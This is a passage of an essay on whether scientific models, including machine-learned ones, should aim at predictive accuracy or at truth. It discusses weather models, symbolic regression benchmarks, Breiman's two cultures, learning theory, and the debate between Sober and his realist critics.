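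A high score does not show that an artificial agent has learned the laws of its surroundings, even though agents that learn by acting gather varied data. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an internal simulation of simple mechanical systems, such as a pendulum, and use it to choose their actions. Some agents that learned from camera images earned high rewards although their simulations became inaccurate within a few steps. They then removed the parts of one agent that estimate rewards and propose actions, so that it planned with its simulation alone. Its rewards dropped sharply on the two tasks where the simulation was poor. In another agent trained on 30 tasks, they found no correlation between reward and the accuracy of the simulation.

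### Storms that could not happen

Many machine-learned weather models are trained to minimise the squared error at each place, which can favour a forecast of something that never happens. If a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it strikes and calm in the other, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 15 metres per second in both.

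| Forecast | Average squared error | Sum of squared wind speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in one town, 0 in the other | 450 | 900 |
| 15 in both towns | 225 | 450 |

The blurred forecast has half the error, but it describes weather that cannot occur. It also has only half of the storm's energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of the wind speed. The average of the possible outcomes always has the lowest expected squared error. Possible outcomes differ more at longer forecast times, so a network trained to minimize squared error smooths away more detail the further ahead it predicts.

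Generative models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) avoid the blurring by learning to draw one possible state of the weather at a time. Each draw shows a sharp storm in one town or the other, and many draws together show how likely each outcome is. In the example, a single draw from a perfect generative model has an average squared error of 450, twice that of the blurred forecast, but the average of 50 draws has an error of about 230. Forecasters therefore have to judge these models by scores for whole probability distributions, such as the ranked probability score. But a draw can look like real weather and still break a physical law, because the models are trained to produce weather that resembles past weather.

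Researchers can test for the laws more directly by giving a weather model a situation whose outcome they know from theory. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) reports four such tests of Huawei's Pangu-Weather. One applied steady heating to the tropics, one tested how winds and pressure readjust after a disturbance, and the other two started an ordinary storm and a hurricane. Each disturbance was local because physics limits how fast its effects can spread, whereas a network that only matched patterns might let them appear far away at once. Pangu-Weather behaved realistically in all four tests, though the match with theory was sometimes only qualitative. These results are better evidence of real structure than a forecast score because the tests went beyond the training data, but they don't show that the model obeys the equations exactly.

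Physical balances matter most in extreme weather, which is rare in the training data. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the Norwegian model Bris maintained these balances in its forecast of storm Poly, which struck the Netherlands in July 2023. They compared it with a conventional model that solves the equations of fluid motion. Bris does as well as conventional models or slightly better on standard scores, but Pasquini and colleagues conclude that their results raise critical questions about how to ensure that its forecasts are physically consistent.

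### Fitting a formula and finding it

Symbolic regression allows the clearest comparison of fit and truth because it returns an explicit formula that we can check against the correct one. *SRCO* (2026) reports both on 120 known physics equations, most of them from Richard Feynman's lectures. It counts a formula as a close fit if its R² is above 0.999, and as exact if algebra can turn it into the correct equation.

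| Method | Close fit | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Operon | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| SRCO | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| PySR | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| E2E | 15.0% | 2.7% |

SRCO fits more equations closely than PySR does but finds fewer of the correct formulas. About five in six of PySR's close fits are the correct formula, compared with about half of SRCO's and fewer than one in five of E2E's. A wrong formula can easily fit closely, since a polynomial can approximate a sine wave over a limited range.

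Some formulas are wrong only because they include needless terms with tiny coefficients. When the researchers deleted every term with a coefficient below 0.00001, SRCO's exact recoveries rose from 28 equations to 34. These terms resemble the unneeded parameters that AIC keeps, but a simple rule removed them. Deleting small terms would not fix a formula with the wrong form, such as a polynomial where the true law is a sine wave.

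Newer benchmarks therefore score fit and recovery separately. *ERBench* (2026) gives two recovery rates. The first counts only formulas that a computer can prove equivalent to the right one, so it may miss some correct answers. The second also accepts formulas that behave correctly, so it may include some wrong ones. The true rate lies between the two. *ERBench* also notes that a failed attempt can still be informative if it contains correct parts of the formula. On eight data sets, *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), a method that aims at recovery as well as fit, found the correct formula more often than any rival and was among the top two in predictive accuracy on every set. Aiming at the right formula evidently need not reduce accuracy much when a short formula really did generate the data.

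These benchmarks supply the data, whereas *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has language models design their own experiments in invented worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one world, gravity falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r², and a constant force also pushes everything north. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since superseded, had 16 rounds of experiments. It found the 1/r law but missed the northward push, and the grader gave its explanation 4 out of 10. It had checked the law partly by measuring accelerations over short times, when a constant push is easy to overlook because the displacement it causes grows with the square of the time.

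## What can scientists learn from a model chosen only for its accuracy?

Researchers who test equation-discovery programs know the right formula in advance, so they can tell when a program finds a wrong formula that fits the data closely. Most scientists have only data and a model that predicts well, and they want to know what they can infer from the model about the world.

### Breiman's two cultures

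The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the *data modelling* culture assume that a particular random process, such as a linear equation plus noise, produced the data, and they estimate and interpret its parameters. Those in the *algorithmic* culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts the output from the inputs, and judge it by its accuracy on new data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought this was a mistake.

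Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, which may be nothing like nature's. He recalled a study that regressed the salaries of university staff on gender and measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although a linear equation might not have described the salaries. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, these tests did not reject a linear equation until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear.

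Breiman preferred to test models by how well they predicted data kept aside, and the methods that people could understand often did worse. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, and Breiman once used one to explain delays in criminal trials to a room of Colorado judges. A random forest may have 100 or more trees, too many for anyone to follow.

| Task | Error rate, single tree | Error rate, forest |
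|---|---|---|
| Identifying letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer data | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes data | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which he illustrated with data on 155 hepatitis patients. A conventional logistic regression predicted who would survive with an error rate of 17.4%, and a forest with 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of each variable in turn to see how much less accurate the forest's predictions became. Either of two variables alone carried nearly all the predictive information, whereas an earlier analysis had singled out four.

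In a reply printed with the paper, David Cox objected that scientists usually start with a question, not a data set, and often need predictions for conditions unlike those in which the data arose. They may want to know, for example, how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10% would affect cancer rates. In another reply, Bradley Efron said that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, finds Breiman's emphasis on prediction unsurprising in someone whose formative work was consulting.

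The river example supports Cox and Efron, since only the less accurate equation, which used rainfall alone, got the effect of rain right. A less accurate model therefore does not necessarily give a worse account of nature. Breiman's own results also support this. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and he noted that many of these regressions usually predict almost equally well but differ in which variables appear important. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. He used such cases to argue against data models, but they are equally a problem for anyone who wants to interpret one accurate algorithm.

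Later statisticians have tried to combine the two cultures. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's Two Cultures*, point out that Breiman left out mechanistic models, such as differential equations derived from a scientific theory. They recommend hybrids in which theory supplies part of the model and a flexible algorithm supplies the rest. The network that had Newton's laws of motion built in and rediscovered his law of gravitation was such a hybrid.

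In *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2018) use algorithms for the parts of a causal analysis that need only prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a drug affects blood pressure, and age and dozens of other variables influence both the dose and the blood pressure. One algorithm predicts the dose from these background variables and another predicts the blood pressure. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the actual value, then regresses the remaining blood pressure on the remaining dose. Suppose also that the true effect is 1, that the part of the dose the background variables can't predict has variance 1, and that each prediction typically differs from the best possible one by 0.1. The resulting bias is then at most about 0.02, because it depends only on products of these errors. Accurate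 predictions are very useful here, but their accuracy doesn't show which background variables the researcher should include.

### From the model to the world

Breiman's scrambling creates cases that hardly ever occur, such as a flood reading on the gauge during a drought. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. A scientist should ask only about combinations of inputs that occur together, though an auditor may want to know how the model responds to impossible ones.

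The best equation for the river's level was Y = 0.091X + 0.909Z, where X is rainfall and Z the gauge reading. Suppose we want to use it to find how the level varies with rainfall. If we raise X by 1 and draw gauge readings without regard to the rain, the average prediction rises by 0.091. If we draw the gauge readings that go with each amount of rain, the readings also rise by 1 on average, so the average prediction rises by 0.091 + 0.909 = 1, which is the true slope of the river's level on rainfall.

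This approach also helps when equally accurate models disagree. Suppose again that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data and y equals both.

| Model | Slope for x₁, with x₂ drawn separately | Slope for x₁, with x₂ drawn to match |
|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| y = x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The three models work differently inside but show the same association in the data. If a model's mean squared error is 0.01 above the lowest possible, averaging its predictions over matching cases gives a curve whose mean squared error relative to the true curve is at most 0.01, because averaging cannot increase the mean squared error. Accuracy therefore supports a conclusion about the world here.

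Freiesleben and colleagues want scientists to state their question in terms of the probability distribution of the data, then check that a perfect predictor would answer it, and only then compute the answer from the trained model, with an estimate of the uncertainty. This procedure yields associations, and conclusions about causes need further assumptions. For the gauge, it gives a slope of 0.952, which is correct as an association but not as a causal effect. The error bound is also an average, so the curve can be badly wrong for rare inputs.

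A more serious objection is that the inputs have to mean something. A doctor has no use for the slope for one pixel of an X-ray image. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a related difficulty for models that find patterns without labelled examples. To translate these patterns into scientific concepts, researchers may need theoretical assumptions about the subject they hoped to learn about, and interpretation methods are poorly suited to supplying those assumptions.

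### Is opacity the obstacle?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they don't understand, though many philosophers think they can't. She discusses a network that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than competing models, but is more opaque. She compares such networks with simple computer models like Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people with only a mild preference for similar neighbours end up living in separate areas. Two programmers could write Schelling's model in different ways, and a sociologist can learn from it without knowing the details of either program.

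Sullivan argues that understanding depends on the evidence that connects a model to its target. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces is no more opaque, but nobody has good evidence of a link between facial features and orientation, so its success explains little.

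Some critics reply that this defence works only for a weak kind of understanding. To explain why a mole is cancerous, we need to know which of its features matter, and opacity hides them. For example, in the case of the networks that relied on doctors' ink marks, medical knowledge connected moles to cancer, but it could not show that the networks were using the moles. In a later paper, Sullivan says that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. This seems right, but those features are hard to identify in an opaque network, so reducing link uncertainty will often require making the network somewhat less opaque.

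Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, has since argued that machine-learning models work as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes to treat them instead as *phenomenological* models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from an underlying mechanism, as Kepler's laws did before Newton. The comparison seems apt, because engineers fit a network to measurements of its target, whereas Schelling made up the neighbourhoods in his model. It also suggests that a scientist who has trained an accurate network lacks an explanation of the pattern more than a link to the target.

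In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, the philosopher Florian Boge links the lack of explanation to the nature of deep networks. He doesn't doubt the value of artificial intelligence for discovery, and notes that two of the 2024 Nobel Prizes went to researchers who had contributed to it or used it. But in an ordinary model of a pendulum, the symbols stand for length and gravity before anyone fits the model to data, whereas the weights of a deep network stand for nothing before training. Even an idealised pendulum model therefore makes claims that scientists can use to explain the pendulum's motion. Boge adds that deep networks are opaque, since we often can't say how training changed a network in response to the data or what the network has learned. Scientists may therefore make discoveries with a network long before anyone can explain those discoveries.

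A network may acquire content during training, which is a possible objection to Boge's worry. The orbit network, for example, came to compute the gravitational force, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the law to set up its training. The worry is therefore strongest in new fields, where scientists have no theory to guide the search.

### What learning theory guarantees

These philosophers mostly take a model's accuracy for granted and ask what follows from it. Statistical learning theory studies when we can expect accuracy on old data to carry over to new data. In the simplest case, a rule sorts cases into two classes, and the training cases and new cases come from the same unknown distribution. The theory measures the flexibility of a family of rules by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family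 can sort in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can separate the corners of a triangle however we label them, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

If a family has VC dimension d, then with probability 1 − δ every rule in it has an error rate on new cases that differs from its error rate on m training cases by at most a constant times

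√((d + ln(1/δ))/m).

With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, and leaving out the constant, this margin is 0.024 when d is 3, 0.10 when d is 100, and 1.00 when d is 10,000. A margin of 1.00 is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) bases a defence of simplicity on this result. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to choose a family with a finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Simplicity here means a low VC dimension rather than few parameters. For example, the rules that sort points by the sign of sin(ax) have one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension. The guarantee is only that the chosen rule will be nearly as good as the best in the family, and the best may be poor.

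In a 2026 paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg defends giving up some fit for simplicity within a large family. Suppose a researcher has 100 nested families with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and 10,000 training cases. She can pick the rule with the fewest errors in the largest family, or she can add a penalty that grows with the dimension. The table gives the margins, again without the constant.

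| Smallest family with the best rule | Margin without a penalty | Margin with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | 0.101 | 0.029 |
| VC dimension 25 | 0.101 | 0.057 |
| VC dimension 50 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| VC dimension 100 | 0.101 | 0.104 |

The researcher gains a lot if a small family contains the best rule and loses about 2% if none does. The penalty is therefore a sensible bet even for someone who has no idea whether a preference for simplicity matches the facts, which answers Norton's suggestion that the preference is good only when it does. The bet is on predictive accuracy, which Sterkenburg regards as a proper aim of inquiry without denying that finding the truth is a different one. Kelly had objected that such arguments concern "passive prediction", whereas people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts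 this as a limit on the theory's scope. Turning the gauge's needle by hand is such an action, so guarantees about undisturbed days don't cover it.

### Testing and falsifying

Vapnik linked VC dimension to Karl Popper's view that a good theory is easy to refute. Popper had defined a similar quantity in 1934, roughly the largest number of observations that can never refute a theory, but the two can differ. For example, one theory might be that a flat surface can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. The VC dimension of such surfaces is 4, but Popper's number is only 2, because three people can be enough to refute the theory. Two women might measure 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, and a man 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. The man lies exactly between the women, so no flat surface can separate him from both.

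This difference reflects two kinds of inquiry. A Popperian scientist is searching for a true law and tries to refute the theory by looking for those three people. Learning theory serves the search for a reliable predictor. It assumes that cases arrive at random and estimates how often the rule will fail, so a rare counterexample hardly matters. Popper had no account of how far we can rely on the predictions of a theory that has survived its tests.

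Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, think that VC dimension, a measure of a model's capacity, can't connect Popper's falsificationism with neural networks, because networks with enormous capacity often predict well. They look at training instead. On their account, each step rejects one setting of the weights in favour of another with fewer errors, and the training method tends to settle on small weights, which they count as a preference for simplicity. They add that philosophers often treat accuracy as a graded form of truth, so in this sense training aims to get closer to the truth.

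That sense is narrow, because a network's answers about which moles are cancerous can be nearly all true while the features it uses to reach them have nothing to do with cancer. Buchholz and Raidl themselves note that training normally reuses a fixed set of data, whereas Popper's scientists design new experiments to expose errors.

### Mayo's objection

At a 2012 workshop on Ockham's razor, Vapnik and Vladimir Cherkassky contrasted two conceptions of science. Mayo (2012), in *Deviates, Sloths, and Exiles*, reports that one was a classical search for the single true model, and the other, modelled on machine learning, aimed only at successful prediction. Cherkassky, in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, maintains that realism is impossible because induction from data is an ill-posed problem, and that instrumentalism is the sound position.

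The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects the choice between finding a true model of everything and settling for accurate predictions, because scientists can learn that a particular claim is right without having such a model. *Ockham Workshop, Day 3* (Shalizi, 2012) summarises her view that the important thing is to probe theories in ways that expose their faults and rule out alternatives. A good fit does not necessarily do this. The quartic that Myrvold and Harper fitted to six planets would have come close to almost any six periods that rose smoothly with distance, so its good fit was hardly a test. Comparing the curve with Uranus, which was not one of the six, was a real test.

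Mayo also asks how the advocates of pure prediction know that looking for mechanisms would not improve their predictions. The orbit networks suggest that it sometimes would in new situations.

Mayo's approach needs a definite claim to test, but scientists can train a network without stating one. They must first interpret the network, for example by using the procedure of Freiesleben and colleagues to extract an association, and then work out what the data would look like if the resulting claim were false. That takes background knowledge, which scientists often lack when they turn to machine learning. Her position therefore describes well what to do with an accurate model, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be anything to test.

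### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes judging a model by whether it is *adequate for a purpose*, rather than simply by how closely it resembles its target. In her view, more accuracy and detail do not always improve a model. Its adequacy depends on the target, but also on who is using the model, how, and in what circumstances. For example, a perfect simulation that takes a day to run is inadequate for a flood warning due in an hour.

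Suppose a warden needs to know the river's present level to within half a unit. The equation with rainfall and the gauge achieves this on about 90% of days, and the equation with rainfall alone on about 38%. But an engineer who wants to know how much an extra unit of rain would raise the river needs the equation with rainfall alone. Both equations are good models, and which is better depends on what it is used for.

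Parker's proposal removes the conflict between accuracy and truth when different users have purposes as distinct as the warden's and the engineer's. Truth still matters, because the engineer needs a model that is right about one causal effect. The proposal also leaves open what counts as evidence that a model is adequate. A high score on held-out data is good evidence that the equation with the gauge is adequate for the warden, but no evidence that it is adequate for the engineer.

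Scientists who want both accurate predictions and a true account of the causes must choose between these purposes when their budget is limited. Medical researchers, for example, may have to decide whether to collect more patient records, which would improve a network's diagnoses, or to run an experiment that could identify a cause of the disease. They cannot use a selection criterion to make this decision, because each criterion presupposes a purpose.

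The choice is harder still because scientists can't foresee every use of a model. Newton's law of gravitation was adequate for predicting the return of Halley's comet, although the first observations supporting it came from planets and moons on much rounder orbits. A researcher could include unforeseen uses among a model's purposes, which would favour models that get the underlying structure right. But nobody can test a model directly against unknown uses, so evidence that it suits them would have to come from the kinds of success that Harper and Mayo describe.

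## Should science aim at accuracy instead of truth?

Parker's proposal deals with one model and one purpose at a time. Philosophers have also asked whether science as a whole has an aim that its methods serve. *Scientific realists* hold that science aims at true theories, and usually add that its best theories are approximately true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes the second claim as a recommendation to believe what our best theories imply about both observable things and unobservable ones, such as atoms. Instrumentalists think theories should be judged by how well they predict.

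### Sober's instrumentalism

Many earlier instrumentalists also held that theories are neither true nor false. Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, rejects this and accepts that statements about mass or charge are true or false. He keeps only the methodological claim that predictive accuracy is the one thing that ultimately matters in judging theories. On this view, simplicity counts only because simple theories tend to predict better, so it gives no reason to choose between two theories that predict equally well.

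Sober asks what aim would make sense of the inferences scientists accept and reject. He does not ask what scientists want, because they want many things, including to impress their colleagues. He compares his approach to the way biologists work out the function of a trait by studying what it does.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that the dispute is merely verbal, because true theories also predict best, so both aims lead to the same choices. Sober replies by considering four kinds of choice.

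| Choice between | What scientists' preferences would tell us |
|---|---|
| A true, more accurate hypothesis and a false, less accurate one | Nothing, since both aims favour the first |
| A true, less accurate hypothesis and a false, more accurate one | Preferring the first favours realism, and preferring the second favours instrumentalism |
| Two false hypotheses, one more accurate | Preferring the more accurate one makes sense to an instrumentalist, but truth alone gives no reason for it |
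| A true and a false hypothesis, equally accurate | A method for choosing between them would favour realism |

Sober uses an example about buses to argue that the second kind of choice is possible even if the truth always predicts best. You want to get as close as you can to Fred's house. One of the buses numbered 1 to 10 stops at his door, but you don't know which, and the other nine leave you 5 miles away. Buses 11 to 20 all stop half a mile away. A low-numbered bus leaves you 4.5 miles away on average, so you should take a high-numbered one, even though you know it won't take you to the door.

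A model with adjustable parameters is a set of hypotheses. The true model contains the best one, but a researcher with little data will probably pick a poor one from it, so a false model may predict more accurately. According to Sober, this is why scientists retain null hypotheses that they know to be false.

The aim also affects what we should conclude from a test. Sober discusses a study of professional basketball in which psychologists could not reject the hypothesis that each player's chance of scoring stays the same throughout the season. They concluded that the "hot hand", a spell in which a player scores more easily, is an illusion. Sober thinks that nobody should believe a player's chances never change, but that the test can suggest that a model with a constant chance predicts better than a more complicated one. Hot hands could be real but too hard to predict to be useful to a coach.

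### What Sober concedes

Sober's conclusion is more modest than his title. He allows that scientists may prefer a true theory to a more accurate false one in other problems, and he invites realists to find examples. His own case gives some support to *pluralism*, the view that truth and accuracy are both ultimate aims. Scientists who retain the null hypothesis judge that it predicts better but is false, and both judgements rest on scientific reasoning. Sober suggests that there may be no further question of which hypothesis they "really" accept. He still suspects that accuracy matters more than truth when data change scientists' minds, because nobody needs data to know that two fields of corn have different mean heights.

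In his later paper he limits instrumentalism to models with adjustable parameters, a position he sums up as "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". Once the data have fixed the parameters, he says, we can judge the resulting hypotheses by how close they are to the truth, as measured by KL divergence.

This position also differs from that of Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of realism. In his *constructive empiricism*, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Sober points out that both realism and constructive empiricism take truth as the aim of science, though constructive empiricism limits this to truth about observable things. Accuracy is a different aim. If 95% of swans are white, the claim that some swans are white is empirically adequate but hardly helps to predict the next swan's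 colour. The claim that all swans are white is not empirically adequate, yet someone who relied on it would be right 19 times out of 20.

### Larski's defence of realism

Larski tries to answer both of Sober's examples on behalf of the realist. He argues that when scientists state the null hypothesis that two mean heights are equal, they mean only that the difference is small enough to ignore. That claim may well be true, so scientists can keep it without giving up truth.

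Sober anticipated this reply. If "small enough" means a tiny fraction of an inch, the claim is still almost certainly false. If it means 2 inches, scientists should not reject the null when they find a difference of 1 inch in a large sample, but they do. With 1,000 plants from each field and a standard deviation of 5 inches, for example, a difference of 1 inch is 4.5 standard errors.

Larski answers that the margin shrinks as the sample grows. He takes it from a formula that Sober reports, which the philosopher Branden Fitelson derived. The null predicts better on average when the true means differ by less than about

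1.35σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of plants from each field. Larski reads this as a confidence interval for the difference, so that scientists who keep the null are only checking whether the difference falls inside it.

This reading doesn't work. Fitelson's formula sets a limit on the true difference, below which the false model predicts better, whereas a confidence interval is a range calculated from the data. With σ = 5 and n = 20, the limit is 1.5 inches, but a 95% confidence interval would extend 3.1 inches on either side of the observed difference. The limit also shrinks as the sample grows, falling to 0.2 inches when n is 1,000. If the true difference is half an inch, the null would be true for a researcher who measured 20 plants and false for one who measured 1,000 in the same fields. Sample size affects the accuracy of a fitted model, but it should not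 affect whether a claim about corn is true.

Larski's argument is stronger for researchers who care only about differences of practical importance. A farmer may ignore a difference of a quarter of an inch however many plants she has measured, because for her the null hypothesis means "no difference worth bothering about".

His answer to the bus example is better. He says an uncertain realist should try to minimise the expected distance from the truth, instead of insisting on reaching it exactly. She would then take a high-numbered bus, just as Sober does. Fatollahi similarly objects that Sober's argument allows no place for approximate truth as an aim. He thinks even the staunchest realist would side with Sober if the only options were exact truth and predictive accuracy.

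Sober grants that the fitted null is probably nearer to the truth, but says that scientists are still declining to reject something they know is false. He also shows that realists have to be careful about how they measure a whole model's closeness to the truth. Suppose the difference between the mean heights could be anything from −100 to 100 inches and is in fact 2. The null is then 2 inches from the truth. The rival model, that the means differ, is about 50 inches away if its distance is the average distance of its members. By this measure the null is closer whatever the true difference is, except for a tie when the means differ by exactly 100 inches. Scientists would then have no reason to look at data before choosing, but they do look, so this can't be the closeness they are after.

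Predictive accuracy avoids the problem because it measures each model by the member that best fits the data. If the realist adopts it as her measure of closeness, she and Sober will choose the same models. Sober says that Nagel's verdict might then be right, and the dispute over these cases largely verbal.

Larski concludes more broadly that selection criteria are neutral between realism and its critics. When the bus passenger gets off, she can measure how far she is from Fred's house. A scientist can check how well a chosen model predicts, but cannot separately measure its distance from the truth. AIC and BIC only rank the candidate models, and the best of them may still be far from the truth.

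### Accuracy as an achievement

In *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, Malcolm Forster asks what science has achieved so far. He says a theory of that achievement should define it, describe the methods scientists use, and explain how those methods lead to it. Predictive accuracy can meet all three demands. It has an exact definition, scientists commonly trade simplicity against fit, and Akaike's theorem explains why doing so tends to improve predictions. Forster calls accuracy a "truth-related" achievement, which makes sense given its link to KL divergence.

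Truth is harder to fit into this scheme. The proofs that BIC is selection consistent explain how a method can lead to the true model, but they assume that the true model is among the candidates.

One can reply that an aim need not be something we can show we have achieved. *Toward a Purely Axiological Scientific Realism* (2005) argues that science pursues truth, and is rational to do so, even if we are never justified in believing we have found it. It follows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who rejects a "realism of achievement" but accepts a "realism of intent". The position is consistent, but it gives scientists no way to judge whether a particular method serves their aim.

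Forster acknowledges that Akaike's explanation covers only *interpolation*, or predicting new data of the same kind as the old. He sees this as a strength of the framework because it makes clear which problems are still open. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, Forster (2006) argues that AIC and cross-validation both leave out the part of a theory's success that comes from the agreement of independent measurements, which Harper also found in Newton's argument for gravity.

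### Would success be a miracle?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". This became known as the *no-miracles argument*, and many philosophers consider it the strongest argument for realism. Fatollahi sets it out in four steps.

1. Our best theories have been remarkably successful at prediction.
2. This success needs an explanation.
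3. A good explanation is that these theories are close to the truth.
4. No other explanation is plausible.

The best scientific theories do more than fit known data well. They are also fairly simple, and some have predicted things that nobody expected. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson pointed out that this implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of an opaque disc, which he considered absurd, but an experiment revealed the spot.

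Critics reply that some successful theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, turned out to be false. They also object that the argument infers that something is true because it would best explain the evidence. The two sides already disagree about whether we can trust such inferences about unobservable things. Some realists use an inference of the same kind to argue that these inferences are reliable. Lin doesn't think this circularity is vicious, but doubts that the defense will persuade anyone who is undecided.

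Fatollahi leaves these objections aside and asks how much the argument would prove if they all failed. The third step relies on closeness to the truth, a vague notion that he makes precise with KL divergence. He applies it only to the parts of a theory that directly yield predictions. If those parts are close to the truth in this sense, we should expect the theory to predict well. Otherwise, its long record of success is an improbable coincidence. So the success does require closeness in KL divergence.

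Explaining a theory's successful predictions by its predictive accuracy may sound like saying that it predicts well because it predicts well. Fatollahi compares the explanation to saying that a coin landed heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses because it is fair. Fairness explains the result because it is a general tendency, while the tosses are one particular series. He admits that the explanation is thin.

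But it is enough to weaken the no-miracles argument. A theory can be close to the truth in KL divergence and still have the wrong form or the wrong causes, as in the examples of gravity and the two waves. The success of science therefore gives a realist much less support than she needs to believe a theory's basic picture of the world. Fatollahi does not deny that success is some evidence for that picture.

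### Why are our theories so close?

The realist's best reply is that closeness in KL divergence itself needs explaining. The philosopher Arthur Fine suggested that science succeeds because its theories are reliable instruments. Stathis Psillos replied that it would be strange if human inventions happened to be reliable, and that their approximate truth would explain their reliability. He could say the same about closeness in KL divergence.

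Fatollahi replies that we need to explain why the theory scientists hold, whichever it is, tends to be close to the truth. The closeness of a particular theory needs no further explanation, because it follows from what the theory says and what the world is like. He argues that scientists select for closeness by replacing theories with others that fit the data better or are simpler. Akaike's results imply that this tends to reduce KL divergence, and the selection doesn't depend on whether anyone's basic ideas are true.

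One might object that scientists would have to weigh fit against simplicity exactly as AIC does. Fatollahi thinks the exact weights matter little when there are plenty of data. Suppose one theory fits better than another by 0.01 units of log-likelihood per observation but has ten more parameters.

| Observations | Improvement in fit, on the AIC scale | AIC's penalty | BIC's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
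| 100 | 2 | 20 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 92 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 115 |

With 10,000 observations or more, the better-fitting theory wins under either rule. Simplicity then decides only between theories that fit about equally well, and Fatollahi believes scientists treat it this way. They may keep a simple theory that conflicts with some observations, but they expect to resolve the conflict. They don't argue that simplicity makes up for a permanent error.

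Selection can only pick the best of the available theories, so Fatollahi needs two further assumptions. The first is that scientists do not consider too many theories, which seems safe. The second is that some of the theories they consider are close to the truth. He thinks this is true of physics but may not yet be true of psychology.

The realist can ask why physicists manage to think of such theories. Richard Boyd argued that scientists rely on their existing theories to decide which properties are natural and which equations are simple, and that this would not work unless those theories were approximately true. Fatollahi replies that physicists after Newton, for example, took mass to be a natural property because simple laws about mass fitted the data. So the same process of selection improves the list of candidate theories as well as the choice among them.

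This still doesn't explain why any candidate was close. Fatollahi offers two possibilities. It may be a brute fact, which would not be very surprising because being close in KL divergence requires so little. Or evolution may have given us concepts in which simple hypotheses predict well. Evolution would favor good predictions, but true ideas about underlying causes would bring no further benefit.

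Neither is fully convincing. A model can score well on KL divergence without getting much right about form and causes, but its numbers must be very accurate, and that accuracy is what seemed miraculous. Evolution might explain why we are good at predicting the paths of thrown stones, but it is less clear why it would help with the diffraction of light. Fresnel's spot is a further difficulty because it appeared in a new kind of experiment and, as Forster says, Akaike's theorem covers only repetitions of the old kind. Selection for fit and simplicity therefore doesn't explain the successes that impress realists most.

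In *Predictivism and model selection*, Fatollahi (2023) argues that such successes deserve extra weight because a theory that predicted some data comes from a model with fewer adjustable parameters than a theory designed to fit the data. This explains why a correct prediction is good evidence for a theory, but not how the theory came to make it.

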